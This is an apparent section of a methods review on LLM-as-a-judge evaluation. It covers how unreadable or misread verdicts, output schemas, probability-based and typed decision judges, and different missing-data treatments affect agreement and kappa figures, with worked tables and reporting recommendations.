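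The audit also found that the parser had read error messages as answers. The five-token output limit was below the minimum that GPT-5.4's provider allowed, so every request returned an error. The parser searched these messages for letters and by chance found enough correct ones to give GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3 percent. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4 percent.

At least 99.99 percent of the judge's replies were valid JSON for both multiple-choice and open-ended questions. This direct evidence about verdicts suggests that the parser hardly matters for a strong judge with a simple task and a clear format. But valid JSON does not guarantee a correct verdict. People agreed with the judge on all 80 decisions in a random sample, but found seven errors in a second sample of 120 difficult cases. In some of these errors, the judge gave credit although the model being judged had never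 settled on an answer.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 regraded the answers of nine of the models on nearly all the tasks and agreed with GPT-5.4 on 99.6 percent of verdicts. Agreement was lowest on a set of true-or-false questions, where the prompt had told GPT-5.4 to expect a letter. The researchers corrected this error before calculating the scores.

### Which judges lose their verdicts

Studies of judges themselves show a similar concentration of failures. PRIMEAPE's unreadable verdicts came mostly from three small judges and were especially common in Yoruba. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) had models judge the quality of code comments, and the share of unreadable verdicts again depended on the model, the language and the style of prompt. Some judges also returned valid but empty JSON, which a program that checks only for validity would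 accept.

Researchers sometimes exclude judges that format their output badly. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) kept only models that produced valid JSON in at least 90 percent of their responses. One state-of-the-art model left out closing brackets and put spaces in the wrong places, so the researchers made the parser more tolerant to avoid excluding it so early. This is reasonable if they also use the new parser on every model that failed the first test, so that famous models are not treated more leniently than obscure ones.

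The comparison of original and altered responses in *Inside the Unfair Judge* showed that failures can be evenly spread. But the other studies give enough reason not to treat lost verdicts as a random sample. Researchers should count lost verdicts separately for each judge and task, because the average loss can be 5 percent even when one judge loses half its verdicts.

### A second model as the reader

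A team can use another language model instead of a rule to extract every verdict. This handles wording that nobody planned for, such as "I'd go with the second one", but the extracting model can also make mistakes.

*LogicSkills* (Rabern, Mondorf and Plank, 2026) used GPT-4o to extract answers to logic problems and then to do a first check of 100 of those extractions. GPT-4o flagged five. A person reviewed those five and ten of the others, and found one clear error and one doubtful case. In the clear error, the model being tested had revised part of its answer midway and GPT-4o had missed the change.

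Rabern and colleagues report accuracy of 98 to 99 percent, but this depends heavily on GPT-4o detecting its own mistakes, because no person saw the other 85 extractions. An independent check of the same size would be more convincing. The study again concerns answers rather than verdicts, but a judge can reverse its verdict in the same way.

A good extractor must also be able to report that a response contains no answer. Rabern and colleagues trained a small model on other logic tasks, and its accuracy at choosing valid conclusions fell from 36.7 to 21.3 percent. The extractor showed that the drop came mostly from missing answers. The model gave an answer in 97.3 percent of its responses before the training and in only 61.0 percent afterwards. When it did answer, it was right almost as often as before.

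The readers in the study by Cichoń and Dmitruk had to answer true or false, so they could not report a response as unreadable. They labelled more than 99 percent of the responses that had no verdict line. In a separate check, Grok 4.3 returned "not vulnerable" for all 86 empty outputs it received. A rule would have reported these outputs as unreadable.

To guard against invented answers, MedVision requires the reader to quote the sentence in which it found the answer. A program looks for the quotation in the original response and takes the numbers from there, so the reader can't introduce a number that the model never wrote. The protection is weaker for verdicts, because a program can confirm that the judge wrote "B is not better than A" but not that the reader interpreted it correctly.

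The reader also is not given the image or the correct answer, which stops it from favouring answers that are right. For the same reason, a reader of verdicts should not be given the human label. MedVision keeps every answer that the original rule found, so the second reading can recover answers the rule missed but cannot correct those it misread. According to the MedVision documentation, the reader's output can change from run to run, even with randomness turned off, so users should save it.

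Small models can do this work, but they may need training for it. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a model with 210 million parameters on about a million labelled examples to decide whether an answer was correct. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, it agreed with the reference labels 98.5 percent of the time, compared with 88.1 percent for the rule. Qwen-3 0.6B, nearly three times as large but without this training, reached only 50.2 percent, so replacing a rule with a small model without it could lower agreement considerably.

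### Output forced into a schema

A schema describes the fields and values that an output may contain. *ClaimDB* (2026), a fact-checking benchmark, explains how software can enforce one. A program converts the schema into a grammar and, at each step, blocks every token that would break the grammar. If the schema allows only A, B and tie, the judge can't write "10/10" or put its verdict in bold.

Some structured-output tools only instruct the model to use a certain format, and the model can ignore the instruction. Two judges given the same schema may therefore be under different constraints, which makes it harder to compare them fairly. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested three models on 115 items that involved extracting information from audio sources. When the researchers also sent the schema to the provider for enforcement, the share of acceptable JSON rose by 9.6 percentage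 points for each of two Gemini models but fell from 86.9 to 80.8 percent for GPT-5.4.

In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, a schema raised one judge's share of readable verdicts from about 76 percent to at least 99.8 percent. Many of the judge's earlier replies had apparently repeated the same text until they reached the length limit. A schema does not obviously prevent this, since a judge could also repeat itself inside the explanation field. Because the failures almost disappeared, the schema probably changed what the judge wrote as well as where it put the verdict.

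The study compares how stable the verdicts were under each format, but it doesn't check whether forcing the format changed the verdicts themselves. It cites earlier evidence that restricting the format can affect a model's reasoning, and it lets the judge explain its choice before the verdict field. In the test by Nogueira and colleagues, few verdicts changed after a switch from tags to JSON, but the instructions changed too. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, enforcement changed the accuracy of the extracted values by between −0.7 and +3.3 points, which is reassuring, but the task was not judging.

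A better test would give one judge the same items three times, twice in free text and once with an enforced schema. The two free-text runs would show how many verdicts change by chance. Someone would also have to read by hand the free-text outputs that the parsing rules could not read, or the comparison would leave out the items on which the schema should help most.

A verdict can match a schema and still be wrong. *The Constraint Tax* (2026), which studies structured output from small models, therefore stores the original text of each output and records separately whether its form is valid and whether its answer is correct. A team that compares judges could do the same, and could also add "no verdict" to the permitted labels so that a judge that cannot decide does not have to pick another label.

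### Label probabilities

A researcher with access to a judge's token probabilities can compare the probabilities of A and B instead of parsing the text. The comparison also shows how close the decision was, but the label it produces may differ from the one the judge would have written.

In the cybersecurity audit, Gemma-4 scored 45.7 percent on one benchmark when a rule extracted its written answers, but 86.6 percent when the software compared the probabilities of the options. Qwen3.6 did better with written answers, scoring 85.9 percent against 59.2 percent with probabilities. The median difference among the eight affected models was only 2.8 points. These scores measure how well models answer questions, but *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* found in a forced-choice test that judges can show the same kind of difference. Switching every judge to probabilities would therefore help some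 and hurt others.

Errors in stored probabilities are also hard to see because there is no text to read. *Auditing the Judge* recalculated each judge's probability of "yes" and compared it with the stored value, which exposed an outdated file that the study's other checks had missed.

### Models that return only a decision

A newer alternative, the typed decision model, returns a probability for each permitted option and writes no text. Most are language models retrained for this purpose. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested eight of them as pairwise judges alongside seven ordinary language models.

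Decision models make a text parser unnecessary. Their output is unusable only in rare cases, such as when a model gives both responses exactly 50 percent. A typical 2026 language model cost 37 times as much per judgment as a decision model and took six times as long, mostly because it wrote an explanation. On everyday questions, six of the eight decision models gave the same verdict more than 99.7 percent of the time when given the same prompt again.

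The form of the request still matters. When Lukassen and colleagues presented the same text in three layouts, changing the layout altered about 5 percent of verdicts overall, about 1 percent for a model called Jev and 7 percent for one called Kev. Kev never changed its verdict when the researchers repeated a prompt, so chance does not explain its changes between layouts. This is one of the clearest results on format and verdicts, but it concerns the layout of the input, not a restriction on the output of a judge that writes text.

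The decision models were also more biased than the 2026 language models. All eight showed position bias, which had almost disappeared from the newer language models. When the researchers rewrote the better response in an emotional tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99 to 42 percent. The rewriting may also have made the response less clear, so tone may not explain the whole drop.

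Retraining a language model in this way can change its judgment. When the prompt claimed that most people preferred the worse response, Qwen3.8-27B changed 6 percent of its verdicts, beyond those that changed by chance. Two decision models built on it changed 26 and 27 percent. A team that replaces a judge with its typed version to avoid parsing errors is therefore testing a different judge.

The probabilities need checking too. One model, Solar Decide, gave its verdicts on everyday questions an average probability of 90 percent, but only 67 percent of them were right. Position bias is easier to deal with, because a researcher can ask in both orders and average the two probabilities. This doubles the cost, but the total is still far below that of a typical language model. Averaging changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points.

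## What missing and misread verdicts do to agreement figures

Most judges still write their verdicts as text, so a comparison usually contains some verdicts that the parser could not read and some that it misread. Simple arithmetic shows how much either kind can change an agreement figure. For missing verdicts, the size of the change also depends on what the researcher wants the figure to measure.

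### Three treatments of the same 100 items

Rao and Callison-Burch work through an example in which a human and a judge each decide whether responses meet a criterion. Either can answer "cannot assess" if there is too little information.

| Human label | Judge: met | Judge: unmet | Judge: cannot assess | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 30 | 10 | 5 | 45 |
| Unmet | 10 | 20 | 5 | 35 |
| Cannot assess | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
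| Total | 45 | 35 | 20 | 100 |

A researcher can drop the 30 items on which either rater abstained, count every "cannot assess" as "unmet", or keep "cannot assess" as a third label.

| Treatment | Items counted | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the abstentions | 70 | 0.714 | 0.416 |
| Count them as "unmet" | 100 | 0.700 | 0.394 |
| Keep a third label | 100 | 0.600 | 0.370 |

The three accuracy figures measure different things. The first is how often the human and the judge agree when neither answers "cannot assess". The second measures how well the judge separates responses that meet the criterion from all the others, and it gains 20 matches because "cannot assess" now counts as agreeing with "unmet". The third also requires the judge to abstain on the same items as the human. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore describe the treatment of "cannot assess" as a choice of estimand, the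 quantity a study sets out to measure, rather than a data-cleaning step.

Their example concerns deliberate abstention. A judge that answers "cannot assess" has given its verdict, and any choice it would have made if forced is hypothetical. When a verdict is unreadable, the judge has usually made a choice that the parser failed to extract. Human annotators also never label a pair "unreadable", so a third label for unreadable verdicts can never produce a match and gives the same percent agreement as counting them as errors.

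### How far the missing verdicts could move the result

Let c be a judge's coverage and a its agreement with people on the readable items. Let u be the agreement we would find on the other items if we could read those verdicts. Then:

agreement over all items = c × a + (1 − c) × u

The researcher knows c and a. The unknown u must lie between 0 and 1, so agreement over all items lies between ca and ca + (1 − c). The width of this range is 1 − c, the share of verdicts lost. The researcher can report the whole range instead of assuming something about the missing verdicts to get one number. Economists call this approach partial identification, and *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) surveys it.

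Suppose judge X has a coverage of 70 percent and judge Y a coverage of 100 percent.

| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 70% | 100% |
| Agreement, unreadable verdicts dropped | 90% | 80% |
| Agreement, unreadable verdicts counted as errors | 63% | 80% |
| Possible agreement over all items | 63% to 93% | 80% |

X leads by 10 points if the unreadable verdicts are dropped, but Y leads by 17 if they are counted as errors. The range for X includes 80 percent, so these figures cannot show which judge agrees with people more often.

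X overtakes Y if more than (80 − 63) / 30, or about 57 percent, of its lost verdicts match the human labels. Suppose the test has 1,000 items, so X has lost 300 verdicts. Someone reads 60 of those outputs, chosen at random, without seeing the human labels, and finds verdicts that match in 45 cases, or 75 percent. The margin of error is about 11 points either way, so X is very probably the better judge. Its estimated agreement over all items is 63 + 0.30 × 75, or 85.5 percent.

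Y may still be the better choice for someone who has to use the existing parser. They get 63 correct, usable verdicts per 100 items from X and 80 from Y, no matter how many of X's lost verdicts were correct.

With real data, the range of possible agreement can be very wide or too narrow to matter. In PRIMEAPE's English results, Phi-4-mini's agreement could be anywhere from 18.0 to 65.7 percent, because the parser read only about half of its verdicts. The parser read every GPT-4o-mini verdict, giving 28.2 percent agreement, so either judge could be ahead. In *Thinking Inertia*, by contrast, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same label to 96.92 percent of 572,645 outputs. The researchers excluded the 43 outputs that Opus had not labelled and report the number that remained. Even if the judges had disagreed on all 43, agreement would have been 96.91 percent.

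### When dropping items does no harm

The formula also implies that dropping unreadable verdicts raises the agreement figure by (1 − c) × (a − u). If a judge loses 30 percent of its verdicts and those would have agreed with people 10 percentage points less often than the rest, the reported figure is 3 points too high. The error is zero when u equals a, however many verdicts are missing, so dropping items is harmless if the losses are unrelated to whether the judge agrees with people.

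*Weighted Kappa for Interobserver Agreement and Missing Data* (Warrens, de Raadt and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways ratings can go missing, using the standard statistical names. Data are "missing completely at random" if every rating has the same chance of being lost, for example because a network fault drops one request in twenty. They are "missing at random" if the chance depends on something the researcher can observe, such as the language of the item. They are "missing not at random" if, for instance, the chance depends on the lost rating itself, as when a parser often fails to recognize ties.

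The term "missing at random" is misleading, because such losses can bias the overall result. Suppose half of a test is in English and half is in Yoruba, and a judge agrees with people 80 percent of the time in English and 60 percent in Yoruba. Its true agreement is 70 percent. If the parser reads all the English verdicts but only a fifth of the Yoruba ones, the reported figure is about 77 percent. The researcher can correct this by calculating agreement for each language and weighting the two equally, as in the original test, provided that the losses within each language are unrelated to agreement. If the losses depend on the verdict itself, no such correction works unless someone reads the lost outputs.

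### Scoring only the items that every judge answered

Comparing judges only on items where all of them gave a readable verdict may be fairer, because every judge is scored on the same items and none gains by skipping the hard ones. However, the shared items may be unusually easy.

In the next table, judges X and Y have the same totals as before. The test has 60 easy items and 40 hard ones, and all of X's unreadable verdicts are on hard items.

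| | Items | Readable for X | X matches | Y matches, all items | Y matches, items readable for X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60 | 60 | 59 | 52 | 52 |
| Hard | 40 | 10 | 4 | 28 | 7 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 63 | 80 | 59 |

On the 70 shared items, X leads by 90 to 84 percent. But X matched the human label on only 4 of the 10 hard items where its verdict was readable. If it did equally well on the other 30 hard items, it would gain 12 more matches and reach 75 percent over the whole test, 5 points behind Y. The comparison was accurate for the shared items, but six in seven of them were easy, compared with three in five in the full test.

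The problem grows with the number of judges, because the shared set can't be larger than the lowest coverage. In PRIMEAPE's English results, Qwen2.5-7B's low coverage would limit the shared set to less than a third of the verdicts, even for the other eleven judges. Large differences in coverage are common. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) used 14 language models to check labels. In that study, 9.7 percent of about 193,000 outputs had no label because the models failed to return one, and smaller models tended to fail more often than larger ones. A researcher who wants to use shared items can compare judges two at a time, which keeps more of the test in each comparison.

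### The same dispute in medicine

Medical researchers have argued for years about unreadable test results. A CT scan of the heart's arteries, for example, is sometimes too unclear to interpret. In *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*, Ma, Suri and Chu (2014) reanalysed 26 studies of these scans. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the scan identifies, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it clears.

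| Treatment of unreadable scans | Sensitivity (%) | Specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 98.0 | 87.4 |
| Count them as errors | 91.7 | 76.2 |

Radiologists call the stricter rule "intention to diagnose". *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends it, along with a separate table of unclear results, because excluding patients with such results could restrict a study to unusually clear cases. *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* similarly warns that a test can look too accurate if researchers exclude patients who are hard to diagnose.

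Ma and colleagues argue that the stricter rule makes tests look worse than they are. In their simulations, leaving out unreadable results gave almost exactly the right sensitivity and specificity. Counting them as errors made both about 12 percent too low when a tenth of the results were unreadable. But every simulation assumed that the chance of an unreadable result depended only on whether the patient had the disease, not on what the scan would have shown. Leaving the results out is bound to work under that assumption, so the simulations cannot show that it is right for actual heart scans, where an unclear image may well come from a patient whom the scan would have misdiagnosed.

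They found that when unreadable results were more common among healthy patients than diseased ones, sensitivity and specificity stayed correct, but the estimated share of diseased patients was wrong. Similarly, if a judge's output is unreadable more often when people prefer B, dropping the unreadable items changes the mix of labels. The researcher can calculate agreement separately for each human label and weight the results by how common each label is in the full test.

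*Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound* also scored a language model both ways, comparing ChatGPT with other methods of classifying 300 ovarian masses as malignant or benign. The main analysis counted inconclusive responses as errors, and a second analysis left them out. Publishing both figures takes little extra work and lets readers choose the one that fits their purpose.

### Kappa with missing verdicts

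Missing verdicts affect kappa in a more complicated way than percent agreement, because they can also change the agreement expected by chance. de Raadt, Warrens and colleagues (2019), in *Kappa Coefficients for Missing Data*, compared three versions:

- **Deletion** leaves out every item with a missing rating and calculates the usual kappa.
- **Gwet's kappa**, named after the statistician Kilem Gwet, measures observed agreement on the complete items but uses all available ratings to work out chance agreement. For a judge, this means using the human labels of every item, including those with unreadable verdicts.
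- **The extra-category version** treats "missing" as one more label.

They started with complete tables of 100 items, removed ratings by chance, and checked how close each version of kappa came to the original value. They repeated this 10,000 times for each condition. One of their tables happens to match judge X. In it, the raters agree on 90 percent of items and use both labels equally often, so kappa is 0.80. One rater then loses 30 percent of its ratings at random. Deletion and Gwet's kappa both gave 0.80 on average, while the extra-category version gave 0.43.

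A short calculation explains the low value. If p is the chance agreement on complete data and the losses are random, an extra category reduces both observed and chance agreement to the share c of their former values:

kappa with an extra category = c × (a − p) / (1 − c × p)

For judge X, this is 0.70 × (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.70 × 0.50), or 0.43. Judge Y's kappa is 0.60 if the human labels are balanced, so the order of the two judges again depends on which version is used.

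The phrase "we counted unreadable verdicts as errors" is therefore too vague to determine kappa. X's percent agreement is 63 percent whether the researcher gives unreadable verdicts their own label or replaces each with the wrong verdict. With balanced human labels, kappa is 0.43 in the first case and 0.26 in the second.

De Raadt and colleagues recommend deletion because it is accurate and easy to calculate, and they advise against the extra category. That is good advice for estimating what kappa would have been with complete data. But someone who wants to know how well a judge and its parser work together may have reason to count missing verdicts against the judge.

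The simulations also covered only two patterns of loss. In one, every rating had the same chance of going missing. In the other, only ratings in the first category could go missing, and deleting the affected items changed kappa by at most about 0.06 in the two-label tables. De Raadt and colleagues did not test the main danger with judges, which is losses concentrated on items where the raters disagree. In the example with easy and hard items, X's kappa would be 0.80 after deletion, but it should be 0.50 over the whole test, given balanced labels and 75 percent agreement.

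For ratings on a scale, such as 1 to 5, researchers often use weighted kappa, which penalizes a near miss less than a large disagreement. Warrens and colleagues tested a method that replaces each missing rating with one from a similar item, and it was less biased than deletion in every case. But this doesn't solve the main problem with judges, because researchers who have only the human rating to go on must assume that lost verdicts relate to human labels much as the readable ones do, without knowing whether this is true.

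### Verdicts that the parser reversed

Misread verdicts leave no gap, so coverage does not limit the damage they can do. In the simplest case, the judge chooses between A and B, and the parser returns the opposite label with probability e, whether or not the verdict was right. A correct verdict then still counts as a match with probability 1 − e, and a wrong one becomes a match with probability e:

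reported agreement = a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e = a − e × (2a − 1)

If the judge agrees with people on 85 percent of items and the parser reverses 5 percent of its verdicts, reported agreement is 0.85 − 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.815, or 81.5 percent. The loss is less than 5 points because some of the reversed verdicts had disagreed with people, and reversing them makes them agree.

When people chose A and B equally often, chance agreement is 50 percent however often the judge picks each label, so kappa is twice the agreement minus one. Substituting the formula above gives:

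reported kappa = (1 − 2e) × true kappa

Kappa falls from 0.70 to 0.63 in this example. An error rate of 5 percent thus removes a tenth of the kappa.

If the parser misreads every judge equally often, the judges stay in the same order and the gaps between them shrink by the same factor. But parsers usually handle some judges' phrasing better than others'. A second judge with a true agreement of 83 percent and no misread verdicts would rank above the first judge, whose measured agreement is 81.5 percent, even though the second is the weaker judge.

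The same formula applies to a parser that guesses at random when it can't find a verdict. Coverage would be 100 percent, but half of the guesses will be wrong, so guessing on 10 percent of outputs has the same effect as misreading 5 percent.

In principle, a researcher who knows e can correct the reported figure by calculating (reported agreement − e) / (1 − 2e). In practice, e comes from a check by hand and is rarely precise. If someone reads 100 parsed outputs and finds five errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 11 percent. The corrected agreement in our example would then lie between 83 and 90 percent, too wide a range to separate two good judges. Fixing the parser and running it again on the saved outputs is usually better.

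The correction also assumes that right and wrong verdicts are equally likely to be misread. Even without that assumption, the true agreement on readable items is within e of the reported figure, because each misread verdict changes the result for only one item. With 5 percent of verdicts misread and a reported agreement of 81.5 percent, the true agreement lies between 76.5 and 86.5 percent.

### Misreading in one direction

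Many parser errors favour one label. For example, a first-match rule may misread B as A more often than A as B. If a judge agrees with people 85 percent of the time, whether they chose A or B, and the parser reads one in ten of its B verdicts as A, the effect on measured agreement depends on how often people chose A.

| Items people labelled A | Agreement before | Agreement after | Kappa before | Kappa after |
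|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85.0% | 81.5% | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| 90% | 85.0% | 85.5% | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| 10% | 85.0% | 77.5% | 0.46 | 0.34 |

When people chose A for 90 percent of items, the parser's errors raise agreement slightly, because many of the B verdicts they change were wrong. Kappa falls in all three cases, which is another reason to report it next to percent agreement.

The first row has the same agreement and kappa as the example with random reversals, so neither measure can show which kind of error occurred, but the label totals can. With random reversals, this judge would still choose A half the time. With errors in one direction, its share of A verdicts rises to 55 percent. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend publishing the full table of human and judge labels for a similar reason. Accuracy and kappa stay the same if the counts of the two kinds of mistake are swapped, so they can't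 distinguish a judge that is too strict from one that is too lenient.

### Twenty-one judges and two sets of items

The largest comparison of percent agreement and kappa for judges shows how much these figures depend on which items they include. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench, collecting about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, kappa was 34 to 41 points below percent agreement for every judge, counting 0.01 of kappa as one point.

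| Judge on MT-Bench | Agreement, human ties left out (%) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.1 | 0.484 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9 | 0.511 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.3 | 0.440 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1 | 0.465 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.9 | 0.396 |

Norman and colleagues conclude that percent agreement greatly overstates how well judges distinguish good responses from bad ones. They attribute the overstatement to chance agreement, which they put at about one third because MT-Bench has three labels.

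The correction for chance alone cannot explain such a large gap between percent agreement and kappa. With a chance level of one third, Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement of 84.9 percent would give a kappa of 0.77, not 0.511. A kappa of 0.511 corresponds to an agreement of about 67 percent. The paper states that percent agreement leaves out the items that people called ties. Kappa most likely includes them, which would explain the difference. Leaving out ties changed GPT-4's agreement by about as much in the MT-Bench results of Zheng and colleagues. If so, the correction for chance accounts for only about half of Gemini's 34-point gap, and the ties account for the rest.

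The JudgeBench results suggest a similar mismatch, although none of the benchmark's reference labels is a tie. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a higher percent agreement than Claude Opus 4.6 (96.4 to 95.6) but a lower kappa (0.841 to 0.875). With balanced labels, that could not happen if both measures covered the same items. Perhaps only one measure left out the judges' own ties or unreadable verdicts. Readers cannot check this because the paper's results tables do not include coverage.

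The study is still good evidence that readers can learn little about a judge from a single agreement figure. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth by kappa on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts when asked again, with a reliability of 0.992, but the share of wins it gave the first response was 19 points away from an even split. Repeating a test would not expose a parser error either, because a parser misreads the same text the same way every time.

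Norman and colleagues also report that the standard way of loading RewardBench for judges that write text puts the better response first in every pair, so the correct label is always A. A judge's agreement then equals its share of A verdicts, which is also the agreement expected by chance, so kappa is 0 for every judge. If a parser recorded unreadable verdicts as A, each one would count as a match. When Norman and colleagues randomized the order, kappa ranged from 0.616 to 0.898.

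Leaving out ties also removes the items on which people saw no clear difference, so a judge that does well without them may not be the best one for a test that includes them. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, examined the broader problem of items with more than one reasonable label. They compared five commercial models as judges of toxic comments. The judge selected using common agreement measures performed 34 percent worse than the one selected by allowing for several reasonable answers. All the formulas above take the human label as given, so they cannot correct for items with several reasonable labels.

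### What a reader needs to recompute the result

Most of the calculations in this section need only one small table per judge, with a row for each human label and a column for unreadable verdicts. For judge X it might look like this:

| Human label | Judge: A | Judge: B | Unreadable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32 | 3 | 15 | 50 |
| B | 4 | 31 | 15 | 50 |

These counts put agreement at 90 percent if the unreadable verdicts are left out and 63 percent if they count as errors. Agreement over all items could be from 63 to 93 percent. Kappa is 0.80 if the unreadable verdicts are deleted and 0.43 if they are treated as an extra category. If judges or people can call ties, the table also needs a row and a column for ties.

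The checklist of eleven reporting practices by Rao and Callison-Burch covers ties and invalid outputs but not the parser's error rate, which no table of labels can provide. A complete report would give the following for each judge:

- The table of counts, separately for each task or language if coverage differs between them.
- The items included in each figure, and the treatment of ties, refusals and unreadable verdicts. If percent agreement and kappa cover different items, the report should give both numbers of items.
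- The number of parsed verdicts that someone checked by hand, and how many the parser had misread in each direction.
- The number of unreadable outputs that someone read, how many contained a verdict, and how many of those verdicts matched the human label.
- The number of calls and retries, and the rule for combining verdicts from the two orders.
- The method of averaging over criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch give the example of a judge with a kappa of 0.9 on an easy, common criterion and 0.2 on a hard, rare one. Its kappa is about 0.85 if the researcher pools all the decisions, but 0.55 if the researcher averages the two values.
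- The prompt, the parser's code and the judge's original outputs, so that a reader who doubts a parsing rule can try another one on the same text.
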